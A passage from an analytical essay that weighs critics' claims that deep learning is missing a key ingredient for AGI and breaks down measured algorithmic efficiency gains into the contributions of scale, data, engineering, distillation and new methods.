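3. Nobody knows how to combine such concepts with probabilities in a general Bayesian network.
4. Neural networks are restricted versions of these probabilistic models.
5. So nobody knows how to do it with neural networks either, and training is unlikely to find the answer by accident.

To illustrate the requirement about raw data, suppose a program works with photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, each stored as a list of 4,096 numbers. To give a probability to "all men are mortal", it must define which of these lists show men. If a better camera then produces photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, each is a list of 16,384 numbers, and the old definition fits none of them. Putting on glasses, by comparison, doesn't change who a person thinks is a man. Constantin calls a cluster of similar data points a percept, and keeps the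 word "concept" for something that still applies when the camera changes.

Her claim about Bayesian networks was roughly right. The logician Haim Gaifman had studied consistent probabilities for statements with "all" and "some" as early as 1964, but his work didn't provide a practical way to compute them. The probabilistic programs of Russell and others can reason about an unknown number of aircraft, but a person has to define what an aircraft is. Nobody had a general method for learning such concepts from raw data.

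The step from Bayesian networks to neural networks is weaker. A neural network becomes a probabilistic model if we give each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. Constantin infers that whatever we can't do with this more general model, we can't do with an ordinary neural network either, except where the ordinary network is more efficient and scales better. But a restriction can make a hard problem easy, as restricting a graph to a tree does for belief propagation. After a reader raised this point, Constantin accepted that something similar might be true of neural networks.

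The bigger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow. Weights that handle "all" and "some" may exist, and training may be able to reach them, even though no programmer could write them down. Nobody could write down the weights of a good Go network either, but training found them. Evolution is an even better counterexample, since it produced people who reason with "all" and "some" without a designer who understood how.

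Constantin anticipated this reply and compared getting AGI by accident from very large networks to getting a cure for cancer by accident from very large biological datasets. She noted that bigger drug-screening programmes haven't reliably led to more successful drugs. The comparison leaves out how networks learn. A failed compound gives a chemist little idea of what to try next, whereas backpropagation uses every mistake to calculate a specific correction to the network. This makes training a much better search method than screening, though it could still settle on something less general than a concept.

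Networks do sometimes learn concepts that nobody taught them. In April 2017, OpenAI reported that it had trained a type of LSTM to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and had found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable.

There is now much stronger evidence that neural networks can handle "all" and "some". The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones. Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and a proof that confused "all" with "some" would fail the check. So a system built on neural networks can reason this way in mathematics, even if nobody can say exactly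 how. But mathematics comes with precise definitions, and Constantin's harder requirement is that a system form its own concepts from messy data.

### Candidates for the missing piece

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that standard neural networks lack variables, such as the x in "for every x, return x". In one experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number such as 1111, it returned 1110. The last digit had been 0 in every training example, so the unit for that digit had learned to produce 0. Most people who see the same examples would copy the 1.

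A network that applied the same weights to every digit, as a convolutional network does, would have passed the test, because it could have learned from the other digits that a 1 stays a 1. Marcus could fairly answer that the network's designer would have supplied the missing piece by hand.

Marcus expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. For Marcus, the other part is symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In July 2025 he claimed vindication when OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 did better with access to tools such as a code interpreter. That is fair evidence that symbols help, but it also makes the missing piece look easy to add, because connecting a language model to a code interpreter took engineering and no new theory of intelligence.

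François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks that AI researchers have confused skill with intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. With enough training examples, a developer can make a system skilled at a known task. Each of Chollet's puzzles therefore has a different rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples.

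Chollet had long doubted that language models could adapt to new tasks in this way. When o3 did well on the puzzles in December 2024, he called the result a genuine breakthrough, though he didn't consider o3 AGI. He suspected that o3, unlike earlier models, searched through possible solutions while it answered. Ndea, the company he co-founded, is trying to use neural networks to guide a search for programs.

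Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) shows how far such a search can get without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, looks for the program that best compresses the examples it receives. It scored 13 per cent on a public set of Chollet's second-generation puzzles, at $0.000035 a puzzle. The best language models score far higher but cost far more to run. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with the previous year's winning neural system, and the combination scored higher than either did alone, as Marcus would expect.

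Yann LeCun's complaint is about what networks learn from and what they learn to predict. In an interview covered in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he compares a language model with a four-year-old. The model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with about 2 megabytes a second reaching the brain through the optic nerve:

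2 MB × 3,600 seconds × 16,000 hours ≈ 115 terabytes

So the child has seen about as much data as the model has read. LeCun concludes that we will never reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

The calculation doesn't establish this. What we see changes little from one moment to the next, so most of those terabytes are repetition, whereas text is already a summary of what people found worth recording. Children born blind learn to reason without any of this visual data. Many leading models also no longer learn from text alone, because developers train them on images too.

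LeCun has also argued that a model that writes one token at a time will drift into error. If each token has a probability e of ruining the answer, then an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 1 per cent and n is 500, that probability is 0.7 per cent. But the formula only holds if the model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often detect an error and backtrack, and Lean catches errors that they miss, which allows proofs to run to millions of lines. The worry is more reasonable for a task such as running a household, where nothing checks each step.

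LeCun's alternative is a world model. A network trained on video turns each scene into a compact description and learns to predict how the description will change. The description can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf. To plan, the system uses the model to predict the results of different actions and chooses the actions with the best predicted result. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, was trained on over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

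LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his start-up, AMI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. In October 2026 he and Randall Balestriero published a study. According to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026), they claim that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If so, good data can replace a great deal of scale, but a better internal picture may not mean that the model can do more.

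LeCun's world models are deep neural networks trained with backpropagation. If he is right, language models lack something that another kind of deep learning could supply, which is a much smaller gap than the one Constantin described.

The ability to keep learning is another candidate for the missing piece. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so anything it discovers later lasts only as notes that somebody puts back into its input. Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* is often quoted in favour of scale, has founded a company called Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts language models at about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that an agent must keep updating its approximations because the world is far more complex than any agent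 or simulator.

Networks need more than ordinary backpropagation to keep learning. New learning tends to overwrite old learning, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and networks can also lose the ability to learn new things. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported an experiment in which a network learned thousands of small image-recognition tasks in a row. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. When they kept resetting a small number of little-used units, a method they call continual backpropagation, the network went on learning. Sutton thinks the ideas behind this method can also solve catastrophic forgetting. If that works in large models, continual learning will need only a modest change to backpropagation rather than a replacement for it.

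The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used continual learning to argue that AGI was not close. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he observed that laboratories were paying a whole industry to build environments where models could practise using a web browser or Excel. He argued that this practice was pointless if models would soon learn such things on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they wouldn't. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel said he had changed his mind and expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason was AI's speed in mathematics. He had previously overlooked the possibility that models with fixed weights would become good enough at research to help work out continual learning.

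Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks the gap is larger than this. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) attributes human intelligence mainly to one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Byrnes considers this algorithm different from language models and more powerful. Language models get much of their ability by imitating what people have written, but humanity as a whole invented language, mathematics and computers with nobody to imitate, so the brain's algorithm must be able to do more than imitate.

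It's hard to know how much weight to give this, because those inventions took billions of people many thousands of years. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems also lets a model discover methods that nobody showed it. Byrnes doubts that more training of this kind can turn a language model into a real continual learner.

A post on LessWrong, *Brains and backprop*, suggests that neuroscience could help settle the matter. If the brain learns by something like backpropagation, deep learning is probably on the right track. If evolution could have produced backpropagation but instead found a method that learns from far fewer examples, researchers probably still have a major algorithm to discover. Neuroscientists used to object that the brain couldn't use backpropagation because it lacks the required return connections, which must exactly mirror the forward ones. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap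 and colleagues found that, at least on some tasks, networks could learn about as well when fixed random connections carried the corrections back. This makes it more plausible that the brain does something similar, but doesn't show that it does. One reader of the post pointed out that the answer might not settle much, because the brain's inborn structure could matter more than its learning rule.

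### Whether a new idea would arrive sooner today

Suppose that one of these critics is right. Many people conclude that AGI must be far off, but Alexander argues that this doesn't follow. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted t years will probably last about another t. Applied to the time between breakthroughs, it gives

P(at least s more years) = t / (t + s)

The formula holds if we have no idea whether we are early or late in the gap. The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance that something equally important will arrive within nine more years. The chance that it will arrive within three is one in four, because the chance that it won't is 9/(9 + 3), or 75 per cent. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the same calculation gives an even chance of an advance on that scale within 16 years and a one in four chance within about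 five.

The same formula also gives a one in four chance that the next breakthrough as big as the transformer will take more than 27 years, and the same chance that the next one as big as deep learning will take more than 48. It also treats any breakthrough of the right size as the one we need, though a new way to generate video might do nothing for continual learning. Alexander's estimate is a good reason not to dismiss AGI as remote, but it is weak evidence that AGI will arrive soon.

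His argument about resources is stronger. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. They could now run a new method in a large data centre almost at once. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, a hundred H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak could do as much computation in about a month as a person's brain does in thirty years. If the missing piece is the brain's algorithm, and that estimate is anywhere near right, existing hardware is more than sufficient. AGI could then arrive very soon after someone finds the algorithm, and building it might not take a giant company.

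Tools and data should help as well. In the discussion of *Brains and backprop*, one commenter guessed that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given a large budget and the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could have nearly matched the best results of 2017 in about three years. A reader of *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement*, Byrnes's 2025 statement of his position, replied that a new paradigm could build on language models even if they don't suffice by themselves. This reader thought that growth in compute and investment alone could justify at most about a 25 per cent chance of AGI within ten years, but that language models added substantially to the case.

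AI research assistants may speed up research less than their own speed suggests. If half the time in a project goes into writing code and running experiments, and AI does that work a hundred times faster, the whole project is only about twice as fast. Most of the remaining time goes into deciding what to try, and a new paradigm has to come from that work. AI may take over this part too, but someone who believes that deep learning lacks an essential idea has reason to doubt that it will.

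How much existing hardware would help also depends on what is missing. LeCun and Sutton want to train neural networks, so today's chips and software would suit their approaches well. A symbolic search like AlexNot runs on ordinary processors and would benefit much less.

Some critics go further and think that the success of language models has delayed AGI. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats Chollet's 2024 remark that OpenAI had set progress toward AGI back by five to ten years. He argued that OpenAI had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that language models had drawn nearly everyone away from other ideas. Pearl has made the second complaint too. A few months after Chollet's remark, though, OpenAI produced the model that he called a breakthrough.

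Alexander agrees that laboratories won't risk much on new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. He thinks this will cause a delay of only a few months, because the laboratories will try the proposals they already have if progress stalls. This holds only if somebody has already developed the right proposal far enough to try. The founding of AMI, Oak Lab and Ndea suggests that investors haven't abandoned the alternatives, but it doesn't show whether any of them is close to working.

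Neural networks were themselves neglected in the early 2000s, when only a few groups still worked on networks with many layers and most researchers considered them a poor bet. After AlexNet won in 2012, most computer vision researchers switched within about three years, and the money and chips soon followed. But AlexNet came 26 years after the paper that made backpropagation widely known. Chollet is right to worry if neglect caused most of that delay, but if researchers were mainly waiting for faster computers and more data, those with a good idea today would have a much shorter wait.

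## What the measured efficiency gains are made of

Algorithmic progress is estimated to reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold or more every year. Most of these estimates measure whatever gains are left after other factors are accounted for, so they can include more than better ways for machines to learn. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho argues that most of this remainder may come from better data, and that much of it may come from a handful of methods that reduce compute more as training runs grow. Ho drew on evidence that was recent at the time, and researchers have since added to it. In experiments that train old and new models side by side, new learning algorithms account for a good deal less of the gain than the totals suggest.

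### Swapping one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated. They date this gain from 2012 to 2023. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, then ran ablations, swapping one component to see what it contributed. For each version, they measured how much compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

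| Newer component | Older component | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09× |

Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range. An optimiser turns the corrections from backpropagation into changes to the weights, and a position encoding marks each word's position in the passage. These are among the best-known improvements of the period, but each cuts the compute needed by less than half. Different schedules for shrinking the weight adjustments during training made less than 5 per cent difference.

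The savings also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by returning four components to roughly their 2017 versions. If the separate savings multiplied, the modern design would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. An ablation can exaggerate what each component contributed because the parts left in the model may no longer suit each other.

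The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at the same loss. A few other improvements were hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took figures for them from other work: about twofold for mixture of experts, up to threefold for better data and about 1.6-fold for better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 to explain.

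### How one invention can look like years of steady progress

Most of the missing factor probably comes from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of similar size, using three days on eight graphics processors for the final experiments. They estimated that no model could get below a loss of about 1.9 on this text, then fitted a power law to whatever loss remained above that floor:

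LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

retro transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 / C^0.089

C is the number of operations used in training. If we plot the loss above the floor against compute, with logarithmic scales on both axes, each formula is a straight line and its exponent is the slope. The transformer's line is steeper, so the two lines move further apart as compute grows. To find how much compute an LSTM would need to match a given transformer, we set the two losses equal and solve for the LSTM's compute:

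C(LSTM) = (39.7/74.9 × C(transformer)^0.089)^(1/0.067)

| Transformer's compute | Loss | Compute an LSTM would need | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 4.72 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14× |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.77 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62× |
| 10²⁰ | 3.14 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280× |
| 10²² | 2.73 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300× |

Every row compares the same two designs. If nobody had improved the transformer after 2017, but developers had kept increasing training compute 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, the saving would still have risen by 59 per cent a year. This is because the saving grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.33. Comparing each year's best model with an LSTM would therefore show exponential algorithmic progress, even though a comparison with the 2017 transformer would show none.

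Gundlach and colleagues make a similar calculation for transformers with mixture of experts. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but it doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer, because the researchers assume a constant twofold advantage over the latter.

If the curves hold as far as the table's last row, a developer without the transformer would have needed 1,300 times the compute. But the transformer's inventors supplied only part of that advantage in 2017. The rest came as other people paid for bigger runs.

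Correcting a mistake about model size had a similar effect. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with 100 times more compute to make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow tenfold. GPT-3, which followed something like the older advice, trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each of its weights. The newer rule recommends about 20 per weight. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula by which the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. Its historical effect is uncertain because outsiders don't know which rule the developers of many models followed.

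For a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold saving to the transformer, 3.7-fold to the corrected model sizes and 2.6-fold to changes whose savings don't depend on scale. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two savings, which depend on scale, make up 88 per cent of the total, measured in powers of ten. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the difference could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions that nobody tested, or error.

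The main weakness is the length of the extrapolation. The experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure extends the lines over another five powers of ten, and only the first row of the table lies within the tested range. Over that distance, a small error in slope becomes very large. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, while holding the losses at 10¹⁶ operations to their measured values, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, with the upper end exceeding the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain.

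The LSTM's slope is also less certain than the transformer's. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few did the same for LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might improve faster. Still, the curves agree fairly well with other work at moderate sizes. They imply a 77-fold advantage for the transformer at 2017 budgets, compared with 60-fold in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and 20- to 50-fold in another study. The claim that the advantage grows with scale therefore seems well supported, but the exact total is not.

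The result also partly reconciles the view that progress came from machines with the view that it came from algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law. So a student with one graphics card has gained more from better chips than from better methods, while the opposite may be true for a company training frontier models.

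### Choosing what to compare with

The saving from mixture of experts may also depend on scale, in which case even less of the measured efficiency gain came from steady small discoveries. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a sevenfold saving at 10²² operations and another that estimates a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the amount, but in both the saving grows with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold saving.

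Forethought also estimates how fast efficiency would have improved if training runs had never grown. Its calculation uses an earlier version of the figures from Gundlach and colleagues and covers 2017 to 2025. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with the historical growth in compute, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of that slower improvement would still have come from replacing the LSTM.

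Large computers probably also helped researchers recognise these methods, because a 100-fold saving is hard to miss, while a 10 per cent saving in a small test could easily be a fluke. Forethought thinks that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody would notice. This supports Branwen's account, in which the algorithms followed the computing power.

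But scale matters much less if developers measure their progress every few months. Davidson illustrated this in November 2026 with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, a 3.3-fold saving. Some of that saving might exist only because the 2026 run was larger. To check, the company could train a model with its 2026 methods and the 2025 budget. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match this smaller model, the saving at constant compute is 2.5-fold, so scale has inflated the estimate only from 2.5 to 3.3.

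The bias is small here because compute only tripled between the two measurements. More importantly, the company was already using the transformer in 2025, so the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM doesn't affect the comparison. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside the companies come from comparisons like this one.

If that guess is right, algorithms could be improving quickly at the leading laboratories. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues would then mainly be evidence against treating a gain measured over a decade as a decade's worth of separate discoveries. Outsiders can't check this without each company's scaling curves for its old and new methods.

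### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that data explains much of the progress that people credit to algorithms, and that we should count compute, algorithms and data separately. Millidge remembers few truly algorithmic improvements that had a massive effect in the preceding years. The main one was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and even that became possible partly because better data had produced models that sometimes got the answer right. But Millidge thought algorithms were beginning to contribute more by August 2025, citing DeepSeek's changes to the transformer and a new optimiser called Muon.

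Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one published training recipe (the network design, the optimiser and their settings) and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data.

The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, draws on a crawl of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to choose text that is likely to improve a model. Some text is easier to predict than other text, so comparing loss would be misleading. Patel and Han instead scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and calculated how much compute each change saved. They trained with up to 10¹⁹ operations.

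At that largest budget, moving from 2019 to 2025 data improved efficiency 12.0-fold, or 1.51-fold a year, and moving from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe improved it 3.7-fold, or 1.24-fold a year. Patel and Han divide 12.0 by 3.7 and report that data contributed 3.24 times as much as the recipes. But because the gains multiply, they have to be compared in powers of ten, and on that scale data accounts for about two thirds of the total gain.

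But these gains don't fully multiply either. Changing the data and the recipe together cut the compute needed 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains (12.0 × 3.7) would give 44-fold. Patel and Han found that the two effects on benchmark scores were mostly additive, with little sign that a newer recipe needed newer data, but this doesn't imply that the compute savings multiply.

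The experiment has several limits, most of which Patel and Han point out. Their largest run used a ten-millionth of the compute in a run of 10²⁶ operations. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from training on only the best text, but a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering helped at low compute but helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter.

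Small runs also understate the value of the recipes. Many changes to recipes keep large runs from breaking down, for instance by preventing sudden, enormous corrections to the weights. Others save memory when the model reads a long document. Neither kind saves much compute in a small run that would have worked anyway. Patel and Han think the recipes' main contribution may have been to make larger amounts of compute usable. The study also starts in 2019, after the transformer was introduced, so it leaves out the biggest change that Gundlach and colleagues found.

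The result also depends on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that mixes web pages with scientific papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, scored lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText. That doesn't mean the Pile was a step backwards, because the benchmarks consist of ordinary English questions, and skill with patents and code doesn't help much with those.

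So the 12-fold figure may not apply at the frontier, but the experiment makes it hard to call the whole remainder "algorithmic". It doesn't shift the credit to hardware, because people had to invent the filters that select better text. Most of the newer datasets in the study are selections from the same web crawl, so developers can't keep gaining from better selection indefinitely without new sources or text written by models.

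### Engineering, and how to count it twice

Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides the remainder more finely. Byrnes thinks that changes to the learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the corrected model sizes, have raised compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. Byrnes separately counts better data, methods that let models handle long documents, and new kinds of training whose benefits can't be measured simply as a saving in compute. The rest is engineering, which Byrnes defines as making a given training program run faster on the same chips.

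Engineering is easy to count twice. In Byrnes's example, a company uses its chips at 60 per cent of their peak speed, then buys more chips. The larger network causes delays, and the figure drops to 40 per cent until the company's engineers find a way to bring it back up to 60. Suppose the company started with 10,000 chips and bought another 5,000:

before: 10,000 × 60% = 6,000 chips' worth of work

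after buying more: 15,000 × 40% = 6,000

after the repair: 15,000 × 60% = 9,000

Actual compute has grown 1.5-fold, and the extra chips account for all of that growth, because the chips run at the same share of their peak speed as at the start. But the engineers did speed up the training run by a factor of 1.5, and they may well record this as an efficiency gain. Multiplying that gain by the growth in chips gives 2.25-fold, which overstates the growth in actual compute.

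New chips can lead to similar double counting. A chip may do faster arithmetic on lower-precision numbers, but a company can use that speed only after its researchers find a way to keep the rounding from harming the model. If this cuts the cost of training by a factor of 1.3, we can credit the saving to the chip or to the researchers, but not to both. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain per year includes this kind of double counting. Byrnes acknowledges never having trained a large language model, so this is an outsider's speculation.

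Published figures show that the share of peak speed that chips reach has hardly changed. A reader's comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, responds to an earlier version of Byrnes's post, which allowed for a gain of up to 20-fold from engineering. The comment lists 30 per cent for an Nvidia program on one chip in 2019, 38 to 43 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips in 2024, and 39 per cent for Llama 4 on 32,000 chips in 2025. All the runs on the list are within a factor of two of each other.

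The revised post accepts that this share stays roughly level from year to year. Byrnes still thinks engineers can speed up a careless first attempt about 20-fold on the same chips, because keeping 32,000 chips as busy as one is hard. Either way, engineering can't explain gains that continue for decades, because a chip can't run at more than 100 per cent of its peak.

### What a $73 copy of GPT-2 owes to each cause

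Byrnes tries the categories out on a real example. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that comes to about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, has since written nanochat, a small open program that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It takes three hours on eight H100s and costs $73, which is about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down like this:

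| Cause | Factor | Share in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning methods | 5× | 25% |
| Better engineering | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |
| Total | 600× | 100% |

Only the total comes from actual costs. The hardware factor is Epoch AI's estimate of 30 per cent a year, compounded over seven years. Byrnes guessed the other three, choosing plausible values that multiply to the right total. Swapping the data and learning-methods factors with each other would give the same total.

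Data probably deserves a large share. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat is trained on pages selected for their educational value, and the test requires knowledge and reasoning. Patel and Han also found that data contributed more than the recipes, though by a wider margin. Training nanochat on GPT-2's kind of data and measuring how much longer it takes would improve on the guess, and would cost a few hundred dollars.

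If the split is about right, new learning methods account for a quarter of the fall in cost, and hardware and engineering together account for a little over two fifths. The remaining third comes from a category that both sides in the argument over machines and algorithms usually leave out, so the split would fully support neither side.

### Cheaper answers and bigger teachers

Apart from the effect of cheaper hardware, the price of running a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year. Byrnes thinks this figure is correct but that most of it comes from distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger and better one, so that small models improve because the larger ones do. If he is right, the falling price is weaker independent evidence of fast algorithmic progress than it looks.

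When a small model is trained on a larger model's answers, measures of efficiency can miss the compute spent on the larger model. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁵ operations training a large model in the first year. In the second year, it spends 10²⁶ on a larger model and another 10²⁴ training a small model on the larger one's answers. The small model matches the first year's score and costs a tenth as much to run. A table of prices would show a tenfold improvement, and so would a table of training compute that counted only the small model's 10²⁴ operations. But the small model depends on the larger model's training, so the developer spent 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations in the second year, about ten times as much as in the first.

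In this example, a bigger budget lowered prices and raised measured efficiency without any new method. Falling prices are therefore weaker evidence of algorithmic progress than they would be if small models learned without help, and they count less against Whitfill's low estimate of 12 per cent a year.

Distillation may also explain some of the very fast catching up that Scher measured. Developers who train on a stronger model's answers do save compute, and so does anyone who runs the small model. But we can't infer from that saving how much compute a developer would need to be the first to reach that level.

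### What OpenAI's losses can separate

In principle, OpenAI's published losses should be clearer than any of these reconstructions, because the company measured 13 of its own models on the same unseen code before any post-training. Longer reasoning can't have lowered the figures, as overfeed.news notes in its list of OpenAI's statements.

Mowshowitz points out that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Starting with GPT-5.3, losses fell about seven times as fast as before, by the estimate of Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham of the evaluation group METR. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token had been rising by about 2 per cent a year, and it began to rise by 17 per cent a year. This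 calculation excludes OpenAI's newest internal model, which has the lowest loss, so the change of pace doesn't depend on it.

This is good evidence against the idea that pretraining had run out of room. But it can't show whether the improvement came from more compute, better methods or better data. Suppose loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, the exponent used as an illustration near the start. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 37 times the effective compute. OpenAI could have got there by training the same kind of model with 37 times the compute, by finding methods 37 times as efficient, or by improving each about sixfold, and a plot of loss against date would look the same in all three cases.

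Training data is a particular concern here because the test consists of computer code. Raschka suggests that some of the gains in pretraining may come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the training text. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if its learning algorithm is unchanged and it is no better at anything else.

The measurements could also be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen code to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

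The most detailed explanation for the timing comes from gw, who thinks OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming together. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one bigger run. On this account, compute and methods both improved, and the sudden change reflects when OpenAI used its ideas more than when it had them.

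Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers proposed on 5 December that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning. If GPT-5.2 used its reasoning far better than GPT-4 could have, that would explain how scores rose steadily during the years when loss was flat. This hypothesis concerns the link between loss and ability, and doesn't explain why loss fell.

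Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, and it too shows losses falling over time. But Kaplan also plots the losses against date, so the curve doesn't help to separate the causes of the improvement.

The plot of loss against training compute that Raschka asked for would help much more. If OpenAI's 2026 models lay on the same curve as its earlier ones, larger runs would explain the whole improvement. If they lay below it, the gap would show the contribution of better methods and data. To separate methods from data, OpenAI could retrain a small model with the old recipe and the new data, as Patel and Han did. It would need to repeat the test at several sizes, in case the new methods save more compute at larger scales. OpenAI must already have most of the figures for the plot, but it hasn't published them.

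## Whether old algorithms would have worked on modern machines

Retraining an old model with one new ingredient shows what that ingredient adds, and people can use the same approach to compare programs and computers from different decades. They can run an old program and a new one on both an old computer and a new one, which gives four combinations. Running the old program on the new computer shows how much faster machines help a method that nobody has improved. To find out how much of the improvement was possible without newer machines, they can run the new program on the old computer.

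### Four cells and two orders

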